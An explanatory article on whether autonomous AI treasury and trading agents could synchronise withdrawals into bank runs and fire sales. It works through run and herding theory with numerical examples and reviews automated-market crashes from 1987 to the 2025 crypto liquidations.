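# Would AI treasury and trading agents herd into financial runs?

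## What runs, fire sales and herding are, and what the agents do

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks by making and acting on a series of decisions with little human input. Some now handle money. A *treasury agent* can move a company's or household's cash between bank accounts, funds and short-term investments. A *trading agent* decides on trades or portfolio changes and places the orders. Central banks have begun to ask whether many of these agents, acting alike at the same moment, could drain a bank's deposits or set off a wave of forced selling faster than people would.

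In a hypothetical case, a news service reports at 10:02 one morning that a mid-sized bank has lost money on its bonds. Several hundred companies keep cash there, and each has a treasury agent that monitors news about its banks. Every agent reads the report within a minute. Each has instructions to limit its company's losses if a bank fails, and each can move money without approval. By 10:05 most of the companies' cash is leaving the bank. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, has warned that similar models, data and objectives could lead thousands of agents to move cash or cut their exposure to a bank at once, as PYMNTS's *What Happens When 10,000 Treasury Agents Make the Same Decision?* (2026) reported.

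### Why a sound bank can fail

A bank is solvent when its loans and bonds are worth more than it owes. It may still lack the cash to repay everyone today, because it lends for years and promises depositors their money on demand. This works as long as only a few depositors withdraw at a time. A *run* happens when many holders withdraw at once from a bank or fund that cannot pay them all immediately without loss. To raise cash, the bank sells assets quickly for less than it could get by waiting, and enough of these losses can make a solvent bank insolvent.

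Investment funds that promise quick withdrawals have the same weakness. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, modelled a mutual fund whose investors can redeem their shares for cash. The model has two thresholds for the state of the economy. Below the lower one, the fund fails whatever its investors do. Above the upper one, it survives even if they all redeem. Between the two, it survives if they stay and fails if they all leave, and economic theory allows either outcome. The worry about agents mostly concerns this middle range, because there the fund's survival depends on what its investors do.

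A *fire sale* is forced selling that pushes prices down and so triggers more forced selling. It can also cause losses for people who never withdrew anything. Shleifer and Vishny (2011), in *Fire Sales in Finance and Macroeconomics*, attribute the forced selling to debt, because a seller that cannot otherwise pay its creditors will accept a price below what the asset is worth. According to Huang, Ringgenberg and Zhang (2020), that low price may also reduce the value of similar assets held by others, which can start a downward spiral in firms' net worth and eventually reduce real investment.

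Suppose the bank in the invented case starts selling its bonds at 10:30 and their price falls. A pension fund that holds the same bonds is now poorer on paper, even though it has no account at the bank. If it has borrowed against the bonds, its lender may demand more collateral, and the fund may have to sell as well. Trading agents with instructions to sell after a given loss would push the price down further. In this way, treasury agents could start a run that leads to a fire sale, and trading agents could continue it.

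### Three routes to the same withdrawal

The rush at 10:05 could have come about in three quite different ways, and the size of the outflow does not reveal which.

*Herding* means setting aside one's own information to copy others. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) say an investor herds if she would have invested on her own judgement but holds back when she finds that others have declined, or the reverse. They imagine 100 investors considering an emerging market, which 20 think is worthwhile and 80 do not. If they pooled their views, they would stay out. But if a few of the 20 happen to decide first, some of the 80 take their decision to invest as evidence that the market is worthwhile and follow, and most of the 100 may end up investing.

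Economists call such a sequence an *information cascade*. In the simplest model, where people decide in turn at a fixed price, it becomes rational to ignore one's own information once one option leads by two among the earlier choices. If each person's private information is right 55% of the time, the cascade settles on the wrong choice about 43% of the time, only slightly better than the 45% for one person deciding alone. A treasury agent would be herding in this sense if it withdrew because it saw others withdraw, even though its own reading of the bank's accounts was favourable.

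In a *common-signal response*, agents act alike because they have the same data, model or rule, not because they copy one another. Each would have done the same if it had been the bank's only customer. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious herding". Their example is a rise in interest rates that leads many investors to hold fewer shares, and they regard the outcome as efficient. That view is reasonable when the signal is true and everyone reads it correctly, but much less so when the agents share a mistake. Several hundred copies of one model, for example, could misread the same report in the same way.

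This is why people worry about *monoculture*, the reliance of many decision makers on the same few models, data sources or vendors. Fritzi Köhler-Geib, a Bundesbank board member, compared it to every equity investor having had exactly the same education, in an interview with Schreiber and Zydra titled *Why AI poses a threat to the financial markets*. Much of the writing on AI and finance calls this effect "herding". In a 2024 brief for the Roosevelt Institute, an American think tank, Todd Phillips used the word for agents that react almost identically because they have similar algorithms and training data, and warned of bank runs and flash crashes as a result. The danger he described is worth examining, but it is a common-signal response, so evidence about whether agents copy one another has little bearing on it.

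In the remaining route, an agent rationally withdraws because it expects others to withdraw. This rests on *strategic complementarity*, a situation in which each person gains more from an action the more others take it. An agent may rate the bank as sound and the news report as wrong, but still withdraw because it predicts that other depositors will withdraw and that the last in line will bear the loss. It need not have seen anyone else withdraw. Bikhchandani and Sharma exclude bank runs from their survey because one depositor's action directly changes another's payoff. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2001) likewise lists payoff interactions separately from social learning and cascades. Monoculture can strengthen this route too, because an agent that has information that its neighbours run on the same model has good grounds to predict that they will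 reach the same conclusion.

These differences should show up in the pattern of withdrawals. When companies react to a common signal, withdrawals cluster just after it is published, in no particular order, and the companies that act alike are those that share a vendor, a model or a threshold. In herding, withdrawals happen in sequence, and the first few strongly influence the rest. Later holders follow the withdrawals they can see even when their own information was favorable, and a small piece of fresh news can reverse the whole movement because it was based on so little information. When expectations drive the run, withdrawals depend on what depositors stand to lose. Uninsured deposits leave while insured ones stay, although both groups read the same news, and a credible guarantee stops the outflow without any change in the bank's assets.

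The routes are harder to tell apart in real data because they can follow one another within a morning, with a shared rule causing the first withdrawals and the visible outflow causing the rest. The New York Fed (2015) criticised earlier empirical work for treating clusters of trades as herding when a public announcement could have produced them. Bikhchandani and Sharma doubt that anyone can always separate the causes, since records of holdings and prices do not show motives.

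The problem may be a little easier with AI agents than with human treasurers. An investigator could in principle rerun an agent on its original inputs, remove the news report in one trial and the data on other depositors' withdrawals in another, and compare the decisions. That would require the logs and the exact version of the model.

Telling these causes apart matters because the remedies differ. More variety in models, data and thresholds would weaken agents' response to a common signal, and a quick correction would help if the signal was false. Variety does much less against a run driven by expectations, because agents with entirely different designs may all predict that the others will leave. Stopping that kind of run requires changing what late withdrawers receive, through deposit insurance, a central bank loan to a solvent bank, or a *redemption gate*, which is a temporary limit on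 withdrawals from a fund. Publishing reliable facts about the bank would help against herding, because holders would have better evidence than each other's behavior.

### What the agents read and what they can do

A treasury agent mostly does routine work. According to PYMNTS's *Why CFOs Are Letting AI Agents Touch Their Cash*, it monitors balances across a company's accounts in near real time and compares them with a forecast of coming payments. It can also draw on yields, credit ratings and news. Its rules set a minimum cash buffer, a limit on exposure to any one bank or other counterparty, a list of permitted investments, and a size above which a person must approve the move. Within those rules, it can "sweep" surplus cash into a money market fund or an overnight deposit and bring it back when payroll is due.

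Such limits protect the individual company but do not make companies act differently from one another. If several hundred finance departments adopt the same rule about leaving a bank after a downgrade, the rule itself would lead them to withdraw together. Approval thresholds do not prevent this either, because several hundred transfers can add up to a run even if each is too small to need a signature.

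A trading agent uses prices, trading volumes, company news and its own current positions as inputs. Its rules typically limit the size of its positions, its losses and the assets it may hold. It can buy, sell, cancel an order or rebalance a portfolio. Breeden (2026) said in *Agents of change*, a Bank of England speech, that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly.

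Agents of either kind can make decisions in very different ways. A fixed-rule algorithm follows instructions that a programmer wrote in advance, such as "sell if the price falls 5%". The Bundesbank's *Agentic Payments* (2026) calls such algorithms deterministic because the same input always gives the same output. They respond to a common signal almost by design, unless their rules take other people's trades as an input.

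*Q-learning* is a trial-and-error method that learns the value of each action from past rewards. In its simplest form, after each attempt the system updates its estimate Q of an action's value by the rule

new Q = old Q + α × (reward − old Q),

where α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how fast it learns. Suppose it values staying in a fund at 1.00 and redeeming at 0.95, and α is 0.1. The fund fails and staying pays nothing. The value of staying drops to 0.90, and the system now favours redeeming. No view about the economy or about other investors enters the calculation, although their past withdrawals may have caused the failure it learned from. Köhler-Geib described such systems as very mechanical: they turn past returns and observed market behaviour directly into actions.

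A *large language model* (LLM) is trained on text and can reason through a written problem and, as an agent, act on its answer. In the experiments by Anand and colleagues, the LLM investors relied on the description in the prompt and patterns acquired in training, rather than learning from repeated gains and losses. Their written reasoning included predictions about what other investors would do. All three routes are therefore open to an LLM agent. Its decisions are also probabilistic, as the Bundesbank stresses, so two copies with the same instructions may answer differently. Commercial products can combine the methods, using a model to interpret information and fixed limits to restrict how it acts.

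An agent's capacity to set off a run also depends on whether it recommends actions or executes them. *AI agents for cash management in payment systems* (Aldasoro and Desai, 2025) describes five levels of autonomy. A "tool" sends alerts, and an "assistant" proposes transfers for a person to carry out. An "operator" executes predefined workflows, an "actor" adapts its strategy within risk limits, and an "agent", in the paper's narrow sense, runs the whole process with minimal oversight. Meow, a vendor describing its own product in *Which platforms let an AI agent identify idle cash and take action*, says it offers customers a similar choice between read-only access, requests to spend, and full autonomy.

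Human approval slows an AI agent down only if the human takes time over it. JPMorgan describes a treasurer who approves an AI system's currency hedge in nine seconds because it falls within limits agreed beforehand, and a finance chief who holds back a proposal to draw on a credit line because the assumptions look stale. In a run, approval as fast as the treasurer's would hardly differ from automatic execution.

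### The case that agents would steady markets

Agents could plausibly make runs rarer. Frightened depositors act on rumours, but an agent can check a rumour against the bank's published accounts in seconds and leave the money where it is. If an asset's price falls below what it is likely to pay, a trading agent with cash can buy while people are still selling. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) gives this some experimental support. Its LLM traders relied more than humans on fundamentals (the value an asset's expected payments justify) and did not reproduce the large bubbles that human traders create. Despite her concern about shared training data, Köhler-Geib said the risks need not exceed those of the past 15 years of algorithmic trading, though she noted that biases like those of human investors can enter the models.

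Aldasoro and Desai found a different kind of caution. They gave ChatGPT's o3 model $10 in available funds, two $1 payments to make, and a possible urgent $10 payment in the next period. The model delayed the small payments to keep the $10 intact, as a careful cash manager might. But they tested only one agent at a time. When one bank delays a payment, another bank has to wait for the money, and they note that cascading delays can end in gridlock.

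Better judgement should reduce herding and help agents dismiss false reports. It offers less protection against runs when an agent correctly predicts that others will withdraw, because withdrawing early is then the sensible choice.

Bargain hunting also has limits. Every bond sale needs a buyer, and a falling price eventually attracts one. A bank deposit has no market price that can fall in this way. The bank pays withdrawals in full until it stops paying, so a depositor who stays gets no discount in return for the risk. A treasury agent restricted to overnight deposits and money market funds also can't buy the bonds that the bank is selling off. Any steadying purchases would have to come from trading agents with spare cash and permission to buy in a falling market.

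## What theory predicts when many depositors or traders decide alike

The risk of keeping money in a bank depends on how many other depositors withdraw theirs. Economists studied this long before AI treasury agents existed, and most arguments about such agents adapt older models of runs, herding and forced selling.

### One bank, two outcomes

The standard model of a run comes from *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983). Suppose 100 depositors each hold $1 in a bank, which keeps $20 in cash and has lent out the other $80. Each dollar of loans repays $1.10 at maturity but sells for only $0.70 today. The bank pays withdrawals in full, first come, first served. Depositors who stay share whatever remains once the loans mature.

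The first 20 withdrawals do no harm, because cash covers them. The other 80 depositors then share $88, or $1.10 each. After that, every dollar the bank pays out costs it $1.43 of loans, and so $1.57 of future repayments. If n people withdraw, where n is between 20 and 76, each depositor who stays receives

1.1 × [80 − (n − 20)/0.7] / (100 − n).

When 34 depositors withdraw (n = 34), the bank has sold $20 of loans to raise $14. The remaining $60 of loans repay $66, which the other 66 depositors share, so staying pays $1, the same as withdrawing. If more withdraw, staying pays less than $1. After 76 withdrawals the bank is empty, because its cash and the sale of all its loans provide only $20 + 0.7 × $80 = $76.

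| Number withdrawing | Payoff from staying | Payoff from withdrawing |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1.10 | $1.00 |
| 34 | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| 50 | $0.82 | $1.00 |
| 70 | $0.31 | $1.00 |
| 76 | $0 | $1.00 |
| 100 | $0 | $0.76 on average |

A depositor does best to stay if they expect about 20 withdrawals and to leave if they expect 60. Either expectation is self-fulfilling when everyone shares it, so the bank survives if they all expect 20 and fails if they all expect 60. In a full run, 76 people get their dollar back and 24 get nothing, so the depositors together recover $76 from assets that would otherwise have been worth $108.

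Diamond and Dybvig argue that a shift in expectations, which "could depend on almost anything", moves depositors from one outcome to the other. In their model, a bank is immune to runs only if it promises early withdrawers no more than its assets would fetch in an immediate sale, but then depositors do no better than if they held the assets themselves.

### Why adding agents does not average out a shared error

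Suppose now that a different treasury agent manages each deposit, and each agent has a 20% chance of withdrawing on any given day. On average 20 agents withdraw, and the bank can pay them in cash. The bank's safety depends on how far the number strays from 20, which depends on how often the agents decide alike.

If each of N agents withdraws with probability p, and any two decisions have correlation r, the variance of the share withdrawing is

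p(1 − p) × [r + (1 − r)/N].

The formula comes from adding variances and covariances. Each of the N agents contributes its own variance, p(1 − p). Each agent's covariance with every other agent adds N(N − 1) terms of r × p(1 − p). The total is then divided by N².

With N = 100 and p = 0.2, the mean is 20 withdrawals whatever the correlation. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the mean, is 4 withdrawals at r = 0, about 13 at r = 0.1 and about 22 at r = 0.3. More agents would help only if they were independent. With 10,000 agents, the standard deviation at r = 0 falls from 4% of the agents to 0.4%, but at r = 0.3 it stays at about 22%. Separate mistakes cancel in a large group because some agents leave too early and others too late, but a shared mistake moves them all in the same direction. The part of the variance that depends on r alone therefore does not shrink as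 the group grows.

The effect on the bank can be much larger than the rise in the standard deviation suggests. If the agents decide independently, more than 34 withdraw on about one day in 3,000. Suppose instead that a common vendor sends a "withdraw" signal one day in five and a "stay" signal on the other days, and that each agent follows the signal about 55% of the time and otherwise decides alone as before. This gives a correlation of 0.3 and the same average of 20. But about 64 agents withdraw on a "withdraw" day and only about 9 on a "stay" day, so the bank crosses the line of 34 one day in five. Other arrangements with the same correlation would give other odds. In this one, the risk is hard to judge from experience because on most days the bank sees fewer withdrawals than it would from independent agents.

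The randomness of LLM agents does not provide much protection against runs. If each copy of a model has a 70% chance of withdrawing after reading a certain report, nobody can predict what a given copy will do, but about 70 of 100 copies will withdraw.

### When agents follow one another

Agents that start with separate information can also come to act alike through an information cascade. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch set out the theory in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (1992), and Abhijit Banerjee published a similar account the same year.

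Suppose treasury agents decide in turn whether to withdraw from a bank, and each has made its own reading of the bank's accounts. The first two find problems and withdraw. The third finds none, but it infers from the two withdrawals that the others did. Their two readings outweigh its own, so it withdraws too. The fourth learns nothing from the third's decision, because the third would have withdrawn either way. The fourth is therefore in the same position and also withdraws. After 50 agents have withdrawn, their decisions still reflect at most two readings, so one published fact that outweighs two readings may be enough to stop the rest.

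More accurate agents would make fewer such mistakes. The chance of a wrong cascade falls from 43% at 55% accuracy to about 25% at 70% accuracy and 6% at 90%. These figures assume that the agents' errors are independent. If the first two agents run on the same model, they may have made the same error, and a third agent that treats their withdrawals as two pieces of evidence would then be counting one error twice.

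Cascade theory seems to fit deposits better than traded assets. After two sales, a bond's price should fall to reflect the bad news they imply, which gives a trader with good news a reason to buy. Romano notes in *Informational cascades in financial economics* that one might expect prices to end herding in this way, although some models still produce cascades in markets. Deposits have no falling price to give the third agent a reason to stay, and each withdrawal moves the bank closer to the point where staying no longer pays.

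### How slightly different signals produce one threshold

Diamond and Dybvig's model does not predict which of its two outcomes will happen. Later economists found that they could often predict the outcome if the people in the model saw slightly different versions of the facts. They call such models *global games*. Morris and Shin's *Global Games* (2000) explains the idea with an example from Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme, who first studied these games.

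Two people each decide whether to invest in a project of quality θ. Investing pays θ if the other person also invests and θ − 1 if not. Staying out pays 0. Whatever the other person does, investing is best when θ is above 1 and staying out is best when θ is below 0. When θ is between 0 and 1 and both people know it exactly, both investing and both staying out are stable outcomes.

Now suppose each person sees θ with a small error of their own. Someone whose signal is below 0 stays out. Someone whose signal is just above 0 sees about an even chance that the other person's signal is below 0 and that the other will stay out. The expected payoff from investing is at best about 0 − ½, so this person stays out too. The same reasoning then applies to slightly higher signals, and so on upwards. It also works downwards from 1. Someone with a signal just below 1 gives the other at least an even chance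 of investing, expects a payoff of about 1 − ½ or more, and invests. The two chains of reasoning meet at ½, where the expected payoff is zero. Each person invests if their signal is above ½ and stays out if it is below, however small the errors are.

Morris and Shin show that a shortcut gives the same answer when there are many players. A player exactly at the threshold acts as if the share of other players choosing a given action were equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%.

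Goldstein and Pauzner, in *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, applied this reasoning to Diamond and Dybvig's bank. Depositors receive slightly noisy private signals about the bank's prospects. In the only equilibrium, those who don't need their cash yet withdraw if their signal is below a threshold and stay if it is above. Most of these runs are still panics. Unless the bank's prospects are extremely poor, each depositor withdraws only because she expects others to, and she expects this because her own signal is poor.

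Goldstein and Pauzner needed a new proof because strategic complementarity in a bank run holds only up to the point where the bank just fails. The reason to withdraw is strongest there. In the example, this happens at 76 withdrawals, when leaving pays $1 and staying pays nothing. Beyond that, each additional withdrawal weakens the reason to join the queue because it lowers the chance of being paid.

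The shortcut predicts a run on the example bank. Suppose that 20 depositors need cash anyway and that another depositor treats every total from 20 to 100 withdrawals as equally likely. Staying then pays her $0.53 on average and withdrawing pays $0.96, so she withdraws, and so does everyone else. She withdraws because staying gains her at most 10 cents and may cost her the whole dollar. The loans would have to repay almost $2 per dollar before she would stay. The calculation leaves out deposit insurance. It also leaves out the cost and trouble of moving money, which treasury agents would reduce.

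### What speed and common data change

In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) model AI investors alongside human ones in a global game. They conclude that AI amplifies existing weaknesses in the financial system, namely borrowing, shortage of cash and opacity, and makes crises faster and more severe.

One of their results is that more precise information for AI agents makes the shift into crisis more abrupt but not more likely. Goldstein and Pauzner's model shows why. Suppose a bank's health is scored from 0 to 100, the threshold for a run is 50, and 20 of its 100 depositors need cash anyway. If human depositors misjudge the score by up to 5 points, 44 of them withdraw when it is 52 and 76 withdraw when it is 48. If AI agents misjudge it by no more than half a point, only the 20 withdraw at 52, and all 100 withdraw at 48. The threshold is the same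 in both cases, but the bank's managers and supervisors can see human depositors' withdrawals build up as its health declines. With AI agents, they see almost no increase before everyone withdraws.

Common data has a different effect. A single threshold exists only if people rely enough on information of their own. When a public signal is very accurate compared with private ones, each person can predict the others' view closely, and both outcomes become possible again. In Morris and Shin's version of the investment game, there is one threshold as long as

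(σ²/τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²)/(σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π,

where σ is the typical error in the private signals and τ the typical error in the public one. If τ is 0.2 and σ is 0.1, the left side is about 3.5, below the limit of about 6.3. If σ is also 0.2, the left side rises to about 16.7, and for some values of the public signal there is more than one equilibrium.

Danielsson and Uthemann reach the same conclusion for AI investors that use common data. Better analysis therefore has opposite effects depending on whether it is independent or shared. An agent that studies a bank independently helps to keep the outcome predictable. But if a hundred agents use the same news feed and the same vendor's credit score, Diamond and Dybvig's model applies again, and a trivial event may decide whether a sound bank survives or fails.

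Speed, unlike accuracy, makes crises more likely in the model, because it raises the threshold below which a crisis occurs. The threshold is proportional to

(1 − µ)p + µ,

where µ is the share of investors that are AI and p is the probability that a human investor acts in time. If p is 0.5, this expression is 0.5 with no AI investors, 0.75 when half are AI and 1 when all are. Slow human investors act as an unintended brake, since some of them are still in the fund when the danger has passed. The doubling depends on the assumed value of p, and an online banking app could raise p without any AI.

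### Forced selling that feeds on itself

A bank or fund that sells assets to meet withdrawals passes the pressure on to everyone else who holds them. Suppose that a shock lowers the price of a bond by 1%. Some holders have borrowed too much or reached their loss limits, so they have to sell, and their selling lowers the price by a further f%. This second fall forces more sales, which lower the price by f × f, and so on. The total fall is

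1 + f + f² + f³ + … = 1/(1 − f).

Writing the total percentage fall as T gives the same answer. T is the original 1% fall plus a further f% for each 1% of the total, so T = 1 + fT, or T = 1/(1 − f). The price falls by 2% in all at f = 0.5, 5% at f = 0.8, and 10% at f = 0.9. If f is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the price drops until the forced sellers have nothing left to sell or someone else steps in.

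The multiplier grows faster than f, so a moderate increase in common behaviour can make the total fall much larger. f is the percentage of the bonds that holders sell after a 1% price fall, multiplied by the percentage the price drops for each 1% sold. If holders sell 2% of the bonds after a 1% fall, and each 1% sold lowers the price by 0.25%, f is 0.5. If trading agents with similar loss limits raise the selling to 3.2%, f becomes 0.8. This 60% increase in selling per round raises the total fall from 2% to 5% when the initial fall is 1%.

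This formula does not include time, so agents that complete ten rounds of selling in a minute instead of a week would produce the same total fall if f stayed the same. But f would probably change, because an investor who needs an hour to value a bond cannot bid for it in the first minute, and with fewer bids each sale moves the price further.

### Agents that lean on the crowd

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) uses similar algebra for agents that respond to each other. Nagaraj and Lee work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board but write in a personal capacity. In their model, the loss from each agent's actions is the sum of a common shock, a random loss of its own, and λ times the average loss of the other agents. The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly each agent's behaviour follows that of the others. The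 average loss across all agents is 1/(1 − λ) times what it would be if they ignored one another, so λ = 0.5 doubles it.

Nagaraj and Lee measure extreme losses by *expected shortfall*, here the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. Suppose the common shock hits 3% of the time and costs each agent 1 unit, and each agent's own losses average 0.15. With λ = 0, the average loss is 0.18. The expected shortfall in a very large group is 0.75, and adding more agents does not reduce it. This limit corresponds to the r term in the variance formula. With λ = 0.6, the expected shortfall rises to 1.875.

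Interaction of this steady kind magnifies only shocks that the agents already share. Without a common shock, their separate losses average out before the multiplier applies, so a large group has higher losses but no tail of extreme ones. Nagaraj and Lee therefore argue that communication between agents is not a systemic risk in itself.

The result changes if λ rises in a crisis. Agents may defer to each other more when they are short of time or when their own evidence is thin. Nagaraj and Lee set λ at 0.1 in calm conditions and 0.6 in stressed ones, which occur 3% of the time. They also remove every common shock, so the agents share no model, prompt or tool. Average losses are then 0.15/0.9 = 0.167 in calm conditions and 0.15/0.4 = 0.375 under stress. The overall mean is 0.173. The worst 5% of cases consist of the 3% that are stressed and another 2% that are calm, so the expected shortfall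 is

(3 × 0.375 + 2 × 0.167)/5 = 0.292.

In this example, losses in the worst cases are almost 70% above the average, although the agents share only the conditions in which they watch each other. Using different models would not help, because there is no shared model to replace. Splitting the agents into groups that cannot observe one another reduces the risk, but only slowly as the number of groups grows. The expected shortfall exceeds the mean by about 0.12 with one group, 0.023 with 16 and 0.011 with 64. Even this reduction requires the groups to come under stress at different times, which is unlikely when a whole market is in trouble.

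Nagaraj and Lee chose these values for illustration, and they call the rise in λ under stress a conjecture that no experiment has tested. If λ were the same in calm and stressed conditions, the extra tail would disappear and only the steady multiplier would remain.

### Changing correlation, buyers and central banks

The simple formulas leave out several things that could make a run or fire sale better or worse. The variance formula treats r as fixed, but agents that act independently on quiet days may all respond to the same alarm on a bad one. An estimate of r from quiet days would then be far too low. Correlation could also fall over time if companies diversified their agents. Nagaraj and Lee suggest deliberately changing which agents can communicate with each other to tell imitation apart from a shared weakness.

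Buyers would weaken the fire-sale multiplier. If they absorbed half of each round of forced selling at unchanged prices, f would drop from 0.8 to 0.4, and the total price fall would shrink from 5% to about 1.7%. Danielsson and Uthemann also consider investors with diverse views, some of whom buy while others sell.

Runs also depend on who is willing to buy the bank's loans, because buyers determine the $0.70 sale price. At $0.90, staying would pay less than $1 only after 56 withdrawals instead of 34, and the bank would last until 92. At $0.50, the numbers are 26 and 60. The price is less likely to fall when one bank is in trouble than when many are selling the same loans. Goldstein and Pauzner similarly argue that an outside investor could plausibly rescue a single bank she knew to be sound, but that a rescue is much less plausible when the run affects the whole system and cash is scarce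 everywhere.

A central bank does not face that shortage. If it lent the example bank a dollar in cash against each dollar of loans, at an interest rate of no more than 10%, the bank would not have to sell anything at a loss. Staying would pay more than $1 however many people withdrew, so nobody would have a reason to run. Diamond and Dybvig suggest that a lender of last resort could serve much the same purpose as deposit insurance, though they model only the insurance.

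A central bank's loan to a bank works best if depositors expect it. In Morris and Shin's model of a currency attack, a larger line of credit prevents attacks in the limiting case purely by changing what speculators expect others to do. A promise of central bank lending might similarly persuade an LLM agent that reasons about other depositors to leave its money in the bank. An agent with a fixed rule to withdraw after a downgrade would withdraw despite the promise, and the central bank would have to make the loan.

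The money would also have to arrive in time. If most of the cash leaves within three minutes, a committee cannot meet before the bank is empty. Danielsson and Uthemann discuss central bank facilities that activate automatically, which would act as fast as the agents. But such a facility might lend before anyone had checked that the bank was solvent.

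## What past crashes in automated markets show

Computers were trading by preset rules long before AI agents existed. Five crashes or sudden price swings since 1987 are the closest real-world record of how trading agents might behave under stress. What the traders had in common varied between these events, and in some of them the lack of buyers mattered more than the number of sellers.

| Episode | What traders shared | Fastest phase | How it ended |
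|---|---|---|---|
| US shares, October 1987 | A rule to sell as prices fell | One day | Federal Reserve support |
| Quantitative share funds, August 2007 | Similar holdings and borrowed money | About four days | Rebound on 10 August |
| US share index futures, 6 May 2010 | Very little: one large order started it | About 13 minutes | Five-second trading pause |
| US Treasury bonds, 15 October 2014 | No single cause known | 12 minutes | Prices reversed by themselves |
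| Crypto futures, 10 October 2025 | Heavy borrowing and automatic closure rules | 40 minutes | Prices settled within two days |

### Selling because prices had fallen

The Dow Jones index of US shares lost 31% in four trading days in October 1987, including 22.6% on Monday 19 October. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), chaired by Nicholas Brady, traced the first losses to ordinary news. A large trade deficit had pushed up interest rates, and a tax proposal had hurt the shares of takeover candidates. Later selling was mostly a reaction to the fall itself, and much of it came from a technique called portfolio insurance.

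Portfolio insurance was a rule for limiting losses. An institution sold shares, or futures contracts on a share index, as the market fell and bought them back as it rose. In a simplified version, a fund has $100 million, aims to keep at least $80 million, and holds shares worth three times the difference. It starts with $60 million in shares and $40 million in cash. If share prices fall 10%, the fund is worth $94 million. That is $14 million above its minimum, so the rule now allows only three times that, $42 million, in shares. The fund has $54 million in shares, so it sells $12 million.

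One fund can do this without trouble, but about $60–90 billion of shares were hedged this way, according to stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, a recollection by a task force staff member. If all of those holdings had followed the simplified rule, a 10% fall would have required sales of $12–18 billion. The insurers were responding to a common signal, and their own sales strengthened it.

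Hedge funds, some pension funds and other active traders expected the insurers to sell more, so they sold first. The price drop they caused led the insurers to sell more. On 19 October, three insurers sold just under $2 billion of shares, and three sold the equivalent of another $2.8 billion in the futures market.

Buyers were disappearing at the same time. Some market makers, the firms that quote prices for both buying and selling, cut back because they feared that a clearing house or a large investment bank would default. The New York Stock Exchange's automated order system became too unreliable for arbitrageurs, who normally buy cheap futures and sell the matching shares, and this broke the link between the futures and stock markets. The Federal Reserve then provided cash and reassurance. The task force concluded that insurers had relied on an "illusion of liquidity": each had always found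 a buyer in normal trading, and their strategy assumed that all of them could find buyers at once.

Others doubted that the insurers had sold enough to matter. Hayne Leland and Mark Rubinstein, the academics most closely associated with portfolio insurance, pointed out that insurers sold only 0.2% of the US stock market's value on 19 October. By most estimates, selling 1% of a company's shares lowers the price by 1% at most. Staff at the US futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC 1988), also argued that the loop between insurers and arbitrageurs caused at most a brief technical adjustment, which followed from a change in what investors thought shares were worth.

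Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012), in *Large Bets and Stock Market Crashes*, reply that the figures for individual companies do not apply to a whole market. Bets arrive far more often in index futures than in a single share. If they arrive 225 times as often, selling 5% of one day's futures volume is like selling 5% of a company's daily volume every day for 225 days. On this basis, they calculate that the insurers' sales should have lowered prices by about 17%. The conventional method gives 0.6%, and the actual fall was 32%.

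The estimate is rough because it applies a formula calibrated on US shares in 2001–2005 to the whole market in 1987. Still, nobody has found news bad enough to explain a 22.6% fall in a day. Mechanical selling probably caused a large part of the crash, though not all of it.

### The same holdings, bought with borrowed money

In the week of 6 August 2007, some hedge funds that used computer models to choose shares suffered unprecedented losses. They bought shares their models ranked highly and sold short those that ranked poorly, meaning they borrowed the shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less. Gains and losses from moves in the overall market were supposed to cancel out.

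Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, inferred from fund returns and a simulated strategy that at least one large portfolio of this type had been liquidated quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded more collateral. Such a sale could hurt other funds with similar positions. In an invented example, a fund has $100 million of capital, $400 million of shares, and $400 million of short sales. A rival with similar positions liquidates, so the shares both funds own fall 2% and the shares both have shorted rise 2%. The first fund loses $16 million, or 16% of its capital, even if the market as a whole has not moved. To restore its original ratio of positions to capital, it has to sell $56 million of shares and buy back $72 million. Those trades then cause losses at other similar funds.

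In a second paper of the same name, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transactions data to date the selling. Their simulations point to a short burst on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening until 1 p.m. Firms that normally made markets in these shares temporarily withdrew capital starting on 8 August, after the selling had begun, which made the losses worse. The strategies rebounded sharply on 10 August, which suggests that prices had moved because of forced trades and not because the shares were worth less.

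The funds could herd without copying one another or even using the same model. It was enough that their models ranked shares in a similar order and that the funds had borrowed heavily.

Borrowing was also central to the crypto crash of 10 October 2025. Much crypto trading uses perpetual futures, contracts that follow a coin's price and never expire. *Autodeleveraging* (2025) gives the example of a trader with $1,000 of collateral and a $10,000 position. A 10% fall would wipe out the collateral, so the exchange closes, or "liquidates", the position before then to avoid a loss of its own. This usually means selling into a falling market, which may cause the next trader to be liquidated too.

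An announcement of large US tariffs on Chinese imports triggered the cryptocurrency crash. According to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026), exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours. The data vendor Amberdata counted $9.89 billion over 14 hours, 70% of it in the 40 minutes after 20:50 UTC. By either count, most traders had no time to add collateral. The investment newsletter insights4vc reported in *Inside the $19B Flash Crash* that 87% of the liquidated positions were bets on rising prices, and that market makers withdrew until almost no buyers were left.

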